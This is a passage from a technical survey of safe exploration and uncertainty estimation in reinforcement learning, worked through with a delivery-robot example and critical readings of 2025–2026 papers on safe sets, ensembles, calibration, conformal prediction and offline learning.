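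$$\sigma_n^2(s) = k(s,s) - k_n(s)^\top (K_n + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} k_n(s).$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the estimate before any data, $K_n$ contains the kernel values between measured points, $k_n(s)$ contains those between $s$ and the measured points, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. Nearby measurements pull the mean towards them and reduce the standard deviation. The pessimistic estimate is then

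$$l(s) = \mu_n(s) - \beta\,\sigma_n(s),$$

where $\beta$ sets the level of caution.

Suppose the delivery robot is exploring a new corridor and needs a floor grip of at least 0.4. Before the robot takes any measurements, its model predicts a grip of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The kernel is a bell curve with a length scale of 2 metres, and $\beta$ is 2. The robot measures a grip of 0.7 at the entrance, with negligible noise. One metre further on, the model predicts 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the lower limit is 0.49 and the robot may proceed. At two metres, the lower limit is 0.30, so the robot must take another measurement before going that far.

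The standard deviation depends on where the robot has measured, not on the values it recorded, so a surprising reading doesn't increase it unless the engineers refit the kernel.

A guarantee usually requires a larger $\beta$ than 2. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard result in which, for a single unknown function,

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\big(\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

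Here $B$ is an assumed limit on the function's complexity as measured by the kernel, and $\gamma_n$ is the most information the measurements so far could have given about the function. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function then stays inside the interval everywhere and at all times. With $B = 2$, $\gamma_n = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is about 6.2, and the robot could advance less than half a metre from the entrance.

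### From SafeOpt to continuous control

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, an early method of this kind, in 2015. It solves bandit problems, so it can test any input it has certified as safe, regardless of which input it tested last. An engineer might use it to try out controller settings.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause extended the approach to finite MDPs in 2016. In an MDP the agent must visit a state to measure it, so their method also checks that the agent can reach each state and return from it. SNO-MDP, a successor from 2020, adds a second phase that collects rewards and guarantees a near-optimal policy.

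Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) moved to continuous states. They used a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from its resting point and decreases over time under a stabilising controller. The system can't leave the region where this function is below a given level, so that region can serve as the safe set. The method guarantees safety and optimality if the dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how fast they change and how complex they are. But Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, point out that it relied on someone resetting the system by hand at every time step. It also had to divide the state space into a grid, which would need ten billion points for a system with ten state variables and ten points per dimension.

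### When the assumptions are wrong

Murali and colleagues prove that their agent never enters an unsafe state, with probability at least $1-\delta$. They assume that large measurement errors are rare, that the starting states are safe, and that $g$ is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant $L$, meaning that its values at two points never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between them. If $s'$ is already in the safe set and $s$ is a new state, the proof rests on

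$$g(s) \;\ge\; g(s') - L\|s-s'\| \;\ge\; l(s') - L\|s-s'\| \;\ge\; h.$$

The left-hand inequality is the smoothness assumption. The middle one holds if the interval for $s'$ contains the true value, and the algorithm checks the right-hand one before certifying $s$.

If $L$ is too low, the agent can enter an unsafe state while the algorithm still reports high confidence. Suppose the robot's engineers assume that grip changes by at most 0.1 per metre, and the lower limit on grip at the entrance is 0.6, so the algorithm certifies the next two metres as safe. If grip can fall by 0.3 per metre, as it might at the edge of a wet patch, it could be zero two metres in. More measurements at the entrance would not reveal this. Engineers can estimate $L$ from data, but the data come from places the robot has already visited, where grip may vary less than in the rest of the building.

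If $L$ is too high, the agent is safe but may be unable to explore. With $L$ at 0.3, the robot could certify only the next 0.67 metres as safe, so on a map with cells one metre apart, it would never leave the entrance.

A mistake in the starting set can cause harm before the agent takes any measurements. The algorithm of Murali and colleagues also can't correct the mistake later, because it sets the lower limit of each starting state to at least $h$ and never reduces it.

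Vignola and colleagues show that even with a correct starting set of policies, an agent can discover only the safe policies it can reach from that set through a continuous series of safe policies. If unsafe policies separate the best safe policy from the starting set, the agent won't find it, however much data it collects.

### How many trips prove that a ramp is safe

Suppose the delivery robot's owners want to be 95% confident that it falls on at most 2% of its trips down the ramp. Without other information, they need to see 149 trips without a fall, because $0.98^{149}$ is just under 0.05. If the true rate were 5%, a test of 149 trips would itself cause about seven falls.

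A ramp that meets the owners' limit can also fail the test. If the true fall rate is 1%, the robot has a 22% chance of completing 149 trips without a fall. Stricter limits require proportionally longer tests, and a limit of one fall in 1,000 trips would require 2,995 trips without a fall.

Safe-set methods need far fewer trials than methods that count accidents because they measure a safety margin. A grip reading of 0.7 is 0.3 above the threshold of 0.4, whereas a journey without a fall shows only that nothing went wrong that time. But the engineers must already know that a grip of 0.4 is enough and that nearby stretches of floor have similar grip.

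Safety during learning therefore requires knowledge that the agent doesn't get from its own trial and error. Vignola and colleagues call the problem "ill-posed" without such knowledge. It can take several forms:

- A safe starting policy, or a set of safe states, gives the agent a place to collect its first data and something to fall back on.
- A simulator can provide a starting policy, but engineers need a limit on how much the simulator differs from the real system.
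- Smoothness lets measurements in one place count as evidence about another.
- Demonstrations and other recordings show which actions have been safe, but only in situations like those recorded.

### A rover on Martian terrain

The computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues instead use a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed radius $\lambda$. A new measurement then changes the estimates for only a few nearby cells, so the computation per update stays constant. However, the intervals include an allowance of $L\lambda$ for differences within the radius, and more data can't reduce this allowance. The agent therefore expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more measurements.

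This also weakens the guarantee on rewards. The guarantee always allows the final policy's return to fall short of the best safe return by more than $2L\lambda/(1-\gamma)$, which is 16 with the settings used in the paper's experiments. If rewards lay between 0 and 1, the highest possible return would be 100.

The researchers compared the method with a version of SNO-MDP on a 40-by-40 grid made from a terrain model of a cratered region of Mars. Cells with slopes above 29 degrees were unsafe, which ruled out a sixth of the grid. The new method explored in 0.79 seconds of computing time without entering an unsafe cell, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and entered one. The new method's final policy earned a mean reward of 0.98, compared with 0.57 for SNO-MDP.

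Murali and colleagues also report that the new method certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674. The 1,979 can't all be different cells, because the grid has only 1,600, of which about 1,333 are safe, and they don't explain the figure. The version of SNO-MDP they used for comparison is also designed to stop expanding its safe set early, and they ran it with settings that differ from the original ones. The speed advantage is more convincing, since it also appeared on a random 20-by-20 grid, where neither method entered an unsafe cell. A single violation is too little evidence to rank the methods on safety, and the experiments didn't use a physical rover.

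### Learned barrier functions

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle much larger problems but accept some risk. Their agent learns a barrier function $B(s)$ from its experience. Unlike the barrier functions that filter actions, this one is low where the agent starts and high in unsafe states. If $B$ is at most $\eta$ at the start, at least $\nu$ in every unsafe state, and rises by no more than $c$ per step on average, then

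$$\Pr(\text{unsafe state within } T \text{ steps}) \le \frac{\eta + cT}{\nu}.$$

The bound is very sensitive to $c$ in long episodes. With $\eta = 0.05$, $\nu = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, increasing $c$ from 0.0001 to 0.001 raises the bound from 15% to more than 100%.

The researchers tested the method on seven simulated tasks. The table shows the number of violations during training, the safety probability certified for the final policy, and that policy's average safety cost per test episode.

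| Task | State variables | Training steps | Violations in training | Certified safety probability | Cost in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 50,000 | 4,211 | 0.643 | 7.8 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 50,000 | 342 | 0.572 | 18.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 200,000 | 24 | 0.972 | 0 |
| Hopper | 11 | 600,000 | 5,250 | 0.958 | 0 |
| Walker | 17 | 600,000 | 7,289 | 0.915 | 0 |
| Ant | 27 | 600,000 | 105,113 | 0.729 | 0 |
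| Humanoid | 376 | 1,000,000 | 923 | 0.872 | 0 |

The final policies for the five larger tasks had no violations in the tests, but during training on Ant the agent committed more than one violation for every six steps. One reason is that the algorithm, as listed in the paper, corrects an action only when the agent is already in an unsafe state. Majumdar and colleagues reply that their formulation deliberately permits some violations, and that most occurred before the later stages of training. They do not report training violations for the four competing methods, so it is unclear whether their method caused fewer.

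The certified probabilities also need checking. The paper's theorem requires the condition on $c$ to hold in every state, but its formula for $c$ takes a minimum over states, which could make $c$ too small. The minimum may be a misprint.

### Starting from a safe policy

Wendl and colleagues give the agent a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, to fall back on. Their method, SOOPER, limits the expected cost of each episode to a budget $d$. Before each action it checks whether

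$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics. If the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6, it may take an action with an estimated further cost of 3. If uncertainty raises the estimate to 5, the cautious policy takes over.

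The agent plans with a learned model in which an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. At that point the agent receives a low estimate of the future reward under that policy, which encourages it to find safe ways of getting more. A bonus for visiting uncertain states helps it learn where the cautious policy isn't needed.

The safety theorem guarantees, with high probability, that every episode stays within budget in expectation, but not that the agent avoids any particular state. It assumes that the cautious policy is safe under every plausible model of the dynamics, and that the true dynamics lie within the learned model's uncertainty. A second theorem bounds the total reward lost during learning. If the dynamics are regular enough, the average loss per episode approaches zero.

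SOOPER met the safety constraint throughout training on five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. It also learned to drive a real remote-controlled race car, which received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs on the car, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy and met the safety constraint throughout.

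The cautious policy helps with exploration as well as safety. In a simulated navigation task with a small goal, agents that started with an untrained policy failed to learn within 200 episodes, even when they could fall back on the cautious policy. Agents that started with a copy of the cautious policy succeeded.

### Testing a policy on several models

Vignola and colleagues sample several possible models of the dynamics and require each new policy to meet the cost budget, less a margin, in all of them. Suppose five models predict that the delivery robot's chance of falling on a new ramp is 0.4%, 0.9%, 1.3%, 1.8% and 2.6%. The average, 1.4%, is within the owners' 2% limit, but the robot can't use the ramp because one model's prediction exceeds that limit.

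The policy must also visit states where the model is uncertain enough for the visit to be informative. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does so, the agent follows it without extra exploration. When no safe policy is informative enough, exploration ends. The researchers prove that, with high probability, every policy stays within the expected cost budget and the final one is close to the best the agent could safely reach.

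The proof requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the true dynamics. For a system with four state variables, $B = 2$ and 95% confidence, the formula gives at least 8,900 samples, but the experiments used 30. The runs with Gaussian process models also used a faster way of sampling that the theory doesn't cover. In these runs, the method had no violations over five training runs on each of two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. A version that enforced the limit only on the average prediction violated it in both tasks.

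The method also ran on the race car, with 45 numbers as input and an initial model trained on recordings of real driving. In three training runs, it improved on the starting policy and kept the energy lost in collisions within its limit. This version uses five neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, and Vignola and colleagues state that their theorems do not apply to it. Its safety depends on the networks disagreeing where their predictions are wrong, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

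## Estimating what the agent does not know

An agent that depends on a learned model also needs an estimate of how wrong that model might be. Its predictions can be wrong for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment. Even with the exact probability of a fall, a robot could not predict whether it would fall on its next run. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more experience can reduce it.

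Suppose the delivery robot has an ensemble of five models, trained separately on records of past trips. Their estimates of the chance of a fall on the ramp are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.14, which give the short route values of 7.52, 7.04, 6.56, 5.60 and 1.28. The mean value is 5.6, the same as if the robot knew that $p$ was 0.05, but the standard deviation is about 2.25. The long route is worth 4, so the short route is better under four of the five models.

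### Splitting the variance

When each member $i$ of an ensemble predicts a whole distribution of returns $G$, the law of total variance separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\,|\,i)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}[G\,|\,i]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average of the variances that the members predict, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. For the five models, the total variance of 109.4 splits into 104.4 aleatoric and 5.1 epistemic, so almost all the variation in the robot's return comes from chance.

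Another common formula, from *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), compares the members quantile by quantile. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, write it as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\tau,i}(\theta_{\tau,i}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\tau\big(\mathbb{E}_i[\theta_{\tau,i}]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\mathrm{Var}_i(\theta_{\tau,i})\big]}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

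where $\theta_{\tau,i}$ is the return that member $i$ expects to fall short of with probability $\tau$. For the same five models, this gives 56.0 and 53.5. The epistemic share rises from 5% to 49% because the formula counts disagreement about the whole distribution, not just its mean. At levels between 0.05 and 0.14, for example, four models predict a return of 8 and the fifth predicts −40. An epistemic uncertainty is therefore hard to interpret without the formula behind it.

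The split also depends on what the model takes as input. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. Suppose $p$ is 0.02 on the 80% of days when the ramp is dry and 0.17 when it is wet. A robot without a moisture sensor finds a 5% chance of falling that more data will not reduce. With a sensor, it can learn to tell wet days from dry ones, so part of the uncertainty that looked like chance came from missing information.

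### Ensembles and random priors

Bootstrapped DQN, which Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, introduced, adapts deep Q-learning to produce an ensemble. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) describes the steps:

1. The network has several output heads, each with its own random starting parameters and its own estimate of the Q function.
2. Each stored step of experience carries a random mask that determines which heads learn from it.
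3. Each head learns towards targets from an older copy of itself.
4. At the start of an episode, the algorithm picks one head at random, and the agent follows that head's estimates until the episode ends.

Following one head lets the agent carry out a long plan, such as exploring a distant corridor, without the interruptions that random single actions would cause. Osband and colleagues report faster learning on most Atari games. The share of data each head received made little difference, which suggests that much of the disagreement between heads came from their random starting parameters.

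That disagreement can disappear during training even in places the agent has never visited. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) addresses this by adding a fixed random function $g_i$ to each trainable network $f_i$:

$$Q_i(s,a) = f_i(s,a) + g_i(s,a)$$

Where there is data, $f_i$ learns to cancel $g_i$, so the members agree. Elsewhere it doesn't have to, so the members can still differ.

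How well this works depends on $g_i$, which is usually an ordinary network with random weights. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) tested such priors on a simple curve-fitting problem. Ensembles with and without them both became nearly certain in the gaps between clusters of training points. The random networks were almost straight lines, so the data on either side of a gap largely determined their values within it. Priors built from random waves kept the uncertainty high in the gaps, but the designer has to choose how quickly the waves vary, much like choosing the length scale of a Gaussian process.

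An ensemble can predict the dynamics rather than the value. In the probabilistic ensembles that Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variances represent randomness in the environment, while the spread of the means reflects a lack of data. To predict a sequence of states, the algorithm feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so small differences between the networks can grow with every step.

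Small MDPs don't need an ensemble. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) maintains a probability distribution, called a belief, over the possible transition probabilities and rewards, and updates it with an exact formula. If the delivery robot starts with every value of $p$ equally likely and falls once in 20 trips, the standard deviation of the short route's value is 2.9. After ten falls in 200 trips, it is 0.76.

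### Dropout at test time

Training and running an ensemble takes more computation with each added member. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this after training, runs the same input through the network many times and uses the spread of the outputs to estimate uncertainty.

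Ian Osband warned of "the dangers of dropout" in the title of a 2016 note. The main objection is that the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose a network values the ramp at 5.6 by adding up ten units that contribute 0.56 each. If dropout removes each unit with probability 0.1 and scales up the rest to compensate, the standard deviation is 0.59, whether the network learned those weights from ten trips or 10,000. With 100 units contributing 0.056 each, it would be 0.19, although the robot would know no more about the ramp. Training can change the weights, and engineers can tune the dropout rate, but nothing in the method ties the spread to the amount of relevant data.

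### Learned return distributions

Distributional RL learns the range of possible returns as well as the average. QR-DQN, for example, learns a set of quantiles by minimising

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,\big(\tau - \mathbb{1}[u<0]\big), \qquad u = G - \theta_\tau.$$

At $\tau = 0.05$, the loss for setting $\theta_\tau$ too high is 19 times the loss for setting it too low by the same amount. The best $\theta_\tau$ is therefore the return that the agent falls short of 5% of the time. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues explain that the learned distribution's variance should approach the aleatoric uncertainty. This variance doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, which requires an ensemble or a similar method to estimate.

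Even the aleatoric part can be badly wrong. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, compared learned distributions with simulated outcomes in three small Atari-like games. The audit looked for states where the agent's two highest-valued actions appeared to involve a risk trade-off, as measured by

$$\Delta = W_1 - |\mu_1 - \mu_2|.$$

Here $W_1$ is the average gap between matching quantiles of the two actions, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their means. $\Delta$ is zero if one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. For the delivery robot's two routes at $p = 0.05$, $W_1$ is 6.0 and the means differ by 1.6, so $\Delta$ is 4.4. The ramp usually gives a higher return but sometimes ends in a fall.

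For each audited state, Prasad restarted the game from saved copies and ran 2,000 simulations per action. The table shows how many of the largest 2% of predicted trade-offs were larger than the simulations could plausibly support.

| Learning method | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

The simulations confirmed none of the trade-offs in 1,617 audited states across all three methods. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and every simulation gave the same return, but the network still predicted a spread of outcomes. Agents trained on the same game from other random starting points rarely reproduced a given trade-off, so the spread seems to come from training rather than the game.

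In a test environment with real gambles of known size, QR-DQN ranked the risks well, and the same audit confirmed 97% of cases. QR-DQN's failures in the other games were therefore false alarms, where the real risks differed little. The results do not show that these methods generally miss real dangers.

### Carrying uncertainty back through time

One-step uncertainty can badly understate what an agent doesn't know about a decision. Suppose the robot is in a familiar corridor, ten steps from the ramp. It can predict its next position almost perfectly, so its one-step uncertainty is close to zero. But the value of heading for the ramp still has a standard deviation of about 2.0, which is the ramp's standard deviation of 2.25 discounted over ten steps at $\gamma = 0.99$.

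*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) carries uncertainty back in the same way that the ordinary Bellman equation carries back value. In discounted form, the equation is

$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} P(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a'|s')\,u(s',a').$$

The local term $\nu$ is the variance due to limited knowledge of the current step, and $u$ is the accumulated variance of the Q value. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$. In large problems, the method estimates $\nu$ from pseudo-counts, which approximate how often the agent has encountered similar states (*Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2019).

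Adding standard deviations instead of variances exaggerates the uncertainty of long routes when the errors at each step are independent. For example, if the reward estimates for 25 steps have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance of the undiscounted total is $25 \times 0.04 = 1$, so its standard deviation is also 1. Adding the standard deviations would give 5, and an agent that explores uncertain options would waste time on long routes. But if the same mistake affects every step, as when a model overestimates grip throughout a building, the errors are not independent and 5 may be the right answer.

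Ensembles of Q functions carry uncertainty back automatically, since each member learns from its own later estimates. Random priors complicate this. Diaz-Bone and colleagues point out that with a prior $g$, the trainable network in effect learns from the altered reward

$$\tilde{r} = r + \gamma\, g(s',a') - g(s,a).$$

If the true reward is 0 and $g$ happens to be −2 now and 3 at the next step, the network learns from a reward of 4.97. The prior therefore adds noise to the values it was meant to supplement.

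DEVOTE learns value and uncertainty separately. One network learns the ordinary value, another learns to cancel the prior in visited states, and a third carries the uncancelled remainder back from later states. On a simulated pole-balancing task, this separation produced uncertainties that tracked the actual errors more closely and identified unfamiliar states better. For exploration, DEVOTE carries back only the size of the remainder, not its sign. This helped the agent find new states, but it produces a novelty bonus rather than a distribution over possible values.

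### Calibration

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, a calibrated 90% interval contains the true outcome 90% of the time, as *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Engineers test calibration by comparing intervals with outcomes they kept out of training. If a robot gives a 90% interval for its travel time on each of 200 trips, about 180 of the intervals should contain the actual time. If only 150 do, coverage is 75% and the robot's estimates are overconfident.

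Intervals for an expected return are harder to test. A single trip down the ramp returns either 8 or −40, so one trip is weak evidence about whether the average is 5.6. The standard deviation of one trip's return is about 10.5, so estimating the average to within a standard error of 0.5 takes around 440 trips. This is one reason audits such as Prasad's need a simulator.

A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. If $p$ is 0.02 on dry days and 0.17 on wet ones, a model that always predicts 0.05 is calibrated over the whole year but doesn't help in deciding when to avoid the ramp. Similarly, when Prasad rescaled the learned distributions to match the simulations, the predictions passed the audit only because they had shrunk until they showed no real trade-offs. A second test therefore checks whether larger predicted uncertainty goes with larger errors. *Reinforcement Learning over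 Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) uses both tests for language models that predict numbers.

Calibration can also fail when the environment changes. In the 2025 Q-learning paper's tests on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, a deep Q-network with confidence bounds became overconfident after such a change. The paper's own method, which detects changes and adjusts its bounds, stayed well calibrated.

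### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Disagreement between ensemble members reveals an error only if the members make different errors. Suppose engineers train five new models on several thousand dry trips, and their estimates of $p$ range from 0.045 to 0.055. In the rain $p$ is 0.20, but the models' predictions don't change because there is no moisture sensor. The standard deviation of the ramp's value across the models is at most 0.24, while the mean is wrong by 7.2.

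A shared training method can have the same effect as shared data. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) notes that the heads of a value ensemble tend to develop similar internal representations when they learn from shared targets. The heads can then agree because of this similarity, even when they have too little data.

Gillis and Trappenberg rate ensembles as the best general method for estimating uncertainty, but their survey deals mainly with classifiers, which don't learn from their own predictions. When Prasad averaged five distributional agents, the share of unsupported trade-offs fell from 95% to 57% in Asterix but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest.

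Carrasco-Davis and colleagues add the distance between the ensemble's predictions and the learning target to the usual disagreement term. This can expose an error that all the members share. If five models value the ramp at about 5.6 but recent trips in the rain average −1.6, the distance is large even though the models agree. However, the agent needs outcomes to calculate the distance, so it can't use it to detect a shared error before the first trip in new conditions.

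Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue that a single probability distribution cannot properly represent ignorance. They recommend alternatives such as credal sets, which are sets of distributions with no weights attached. With a credal set, the delivery robot would report the ramp's value as a range from 1.28 to 7.52 rather than as an average. Credal sets resemble the uncertainty sets of robust MDPs, and both can exclude the truth. The paper's evidence comes from image classifiers.

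### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed coverage, even if the model is poor. For the robot's travel times, the standard version works as follows:

1. Engineers set aside $n$ trips that the model didn't train on.
2. For each trip they calculate a score, here the absolute difference between the predicted and actual times.
3. They sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed error rate. Call it $q$.
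4. For a new trip, the interval is the prediction plus or minus $q$.

With 99 trips and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If that is 12 seconds, the robot adds and subtracts 12 seconds from each prediction. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(\text{actual time is in the interval}\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee holds if the old and new trips are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it is among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that this assumption is very often violated, which can make the intervals misleading.

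The guarantee holds on average across all trips, so coverage can be much lower for one type of trip. Suppose 80% of trips use the long route, where 99% of the intervals contain the actual trip time, and 20% use the ramp, where only 54% do. Overall coverage is exactly 90%. Manchingal and colleagues object that conformal prediction mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. In this version, the interval is no wider on an icy ramp than in a familiar corridor.

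### Why acting breaks the guarantee

Whenever an agent changes its policy, it also changes the data it collects. If the robot starts using the ramp on 80% of trips, coverage in the example falls from 90% to 63%, although neither the building nor the predictions have changed.

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) measured this effect on 192 recorded transitions from a physical robot arm, using a model that predicts features of the arm's next camera image. The calibration data favoured small movements and the test data favoured large ones, for which the model was less accurate. Under the strongest shift, intervals designed to cover 90% of outcomes covered 55.0%.

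The usual repair gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble what the new policy will do:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

Here $d$ is how often a policy visits a state. In the robot's case, ramp trips get a weight of 4 and long trips get 0.25. The threshold $q$ then comes from the weighted scores. In Mittal and Gupta's test, exact weights restored coverage to 91.0% and weights estimated by a classifier restored it to 90.9%. If the estimated weights correspond to a distribution $\hat{Q}$ instead of the true one $Q$, coverage is at least $1-\alpha-D_{TV}(Q,\hat{Q})$.

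Weighting reduces the effective sample size, because a few examples receive most of the weight. Under the strongest shift, the 500 calibration draws were worth only about 73 unweighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 eased this but reduced coverage to 83.8%. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers simulated the change of policy by resampling the same 192 transitions. A real policy may reach states that are absent from the calibration data, and weighting cannot correct for that.

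If the prediction uses the state but not the action, a new policy also changes which outcomes to expect from the same state. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) extends weighting to this case for bandits.

Choosing the policy whose intervals look safest favours candidates that look safe by luck. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, explain that weighted methods guarantee coverage for a fixed policy but not for one selected with the same data. Their method starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action. It uses the safe policy's data to test increasingly permissive limits, and stops before the estimated risk, with a margin for error, exceeds the user's tolerance. The guarantee also covers the selection step, provided the environment itself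 doesn't change. The researchers tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, but not on robots.

Other fixes account directly for the agent's reaction. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that adjust their safety margins to conformal predictions. These adjustments change the agents' behaviour and therefore the prediction errors. The paper compares the scores before and after an adjustment and makes the coverage guarantee robust to the difference. For example, if new margins could add at most 3 seconds to any of the delivery robot's errors, widening the interval from 12 to 15 seconds would preserve the coverage.

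When engineers can't correct for a shift, they may still be able to detect it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests tracking how unusual each new observation is compared with the earlier data. A long run of unusual observations suggests that the guarantee no longer applies. Such checks matter because a guarantee can fail just outside the conditions used for calibration. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) calibrated robot policies at noise levels up to 0.20. The median violation rate rose from 0.044 at 0.20 to 0.087 at 0.25 and 0.112 at 0.30.

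### Detecting unfamiliar states

Detecting unfamiliar states is simpler than estimating value, since a detector only has to raise an alarm. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) distinguish two causes for alarm. The agent may be in a state it rarely encountered in training, or a familiar state may now respond differently to its actions. Value uncertainty can reveal the first but may miss the second. For example, nothing would make an ensemble's value estimates disagree about a ramp that looks normal but has a thin layer of ice.

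Their detector therefore checks what happens after each action:

1. Several networks learn to reconstruct the next state from a compressed version of it, given the state before. They do this accurately only for transitions that were common in training.
2. The agent runs for longer in the training environment, and the algorithm records and sorts the reconstruction errors.
3. The designer picks a threshold from the sorted errors, as in conformal prediction.
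4. In use, the detector raises an alarm if every network's error reaches the threshold.

On the icy ramp, the robot would slide further than usual and the errors would rise. The researchers report up to 17% better detection than earlier methods.

The claim that the detection rate is guaranteed is also too strong. Calibration on ordinary transitions can limit how often the detector raises false alarms, but not how often it misses a real change, because the data contain no examples of one. Even the limit on false alarms assumes exchangeability, but successive steps of a trip depend on each other. A low false alarm rate per step can also add up. At 1%, a robot that makes 200 decisions per trip would average two false alarms per trip.

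The detector also can't flag a changed transition until it has happened. That may be soon enough for a robot that starts to slip at the top of a long ramp, but not for one that has driven off a loading dock. An ensemble can warn before the robot moves, but only if its members' predictions differ.

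## Acting on uncertainty through pessimism, risk aversion and requests for help

An uncertainty estimate has no effect on an agent's behaviour until some rule turns it into a choice. The simplest rules score each action by

$$\text{score}(a) = \bar{Q}(a) + k\,\sigma(a),$$

where $\bar{Q}(a)$ is the average value that an ensemble predicts for action $a$ and $\sigma(a)$ is the standard deviation across its members. For the delivery robot's five models of the ramp, these are 5.6 and 2.25. With $k = 1$, the short route scores 7.85 and the robot takes it. With $k = -1$, it scores 3.35, less than the long route's 4, and the robot avoids it. A rule with a positive $k$ is optimistic, and one with a negative $k$ is pessimistic.

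### Optimism and pessimism

Optimism suits an agent that can make mistakes without serious harm and learn from them. If the robot overrates the ramp, it uses the ramp, collects data and lowers its estimate, but if it underrates the ramp, it stays away and never discovers the error. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, objects to pessimism about epistemic uncertainty because an agent should visit the states with the highest uncertainty in order to learn.

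Pessimism suits an agent that can't correct its errors. If the worst of the five models is right and the ramp is worth only 1.28, a robot that keeps learning might give up on the ramp after 200 trips, having lost 544 compared with the long route. A robot whose policy stays fixed for 1,000 trips would lose 2,720. Pessimism also makes sense when a single mistake could do irreversible harm, since the robot may not get another trip on which to use what it learned.

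### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline RL, the agent learns from recorded experience and can't try actions until training ends. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) suggests offline RL for healthcare and industrial automation, where an expert has to oversee any exploratory action.

Ordinary value learning does badly in this setting. The Q-learning update uses the highest estimate among all possible next actions, including actions missing from the data. Estimates for those actions are little more than guesses, and taking the maximum tends to select guesses that are too high. Suppose the robot has ten untried routes, each with a true value of 4, and its errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 7.1 on average. A robot that could act would try that route, receive 4 and correct the estimate. An offline agent can't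 make this correction, and Bellman updates pass the overestimate back to every state that leads to the route.

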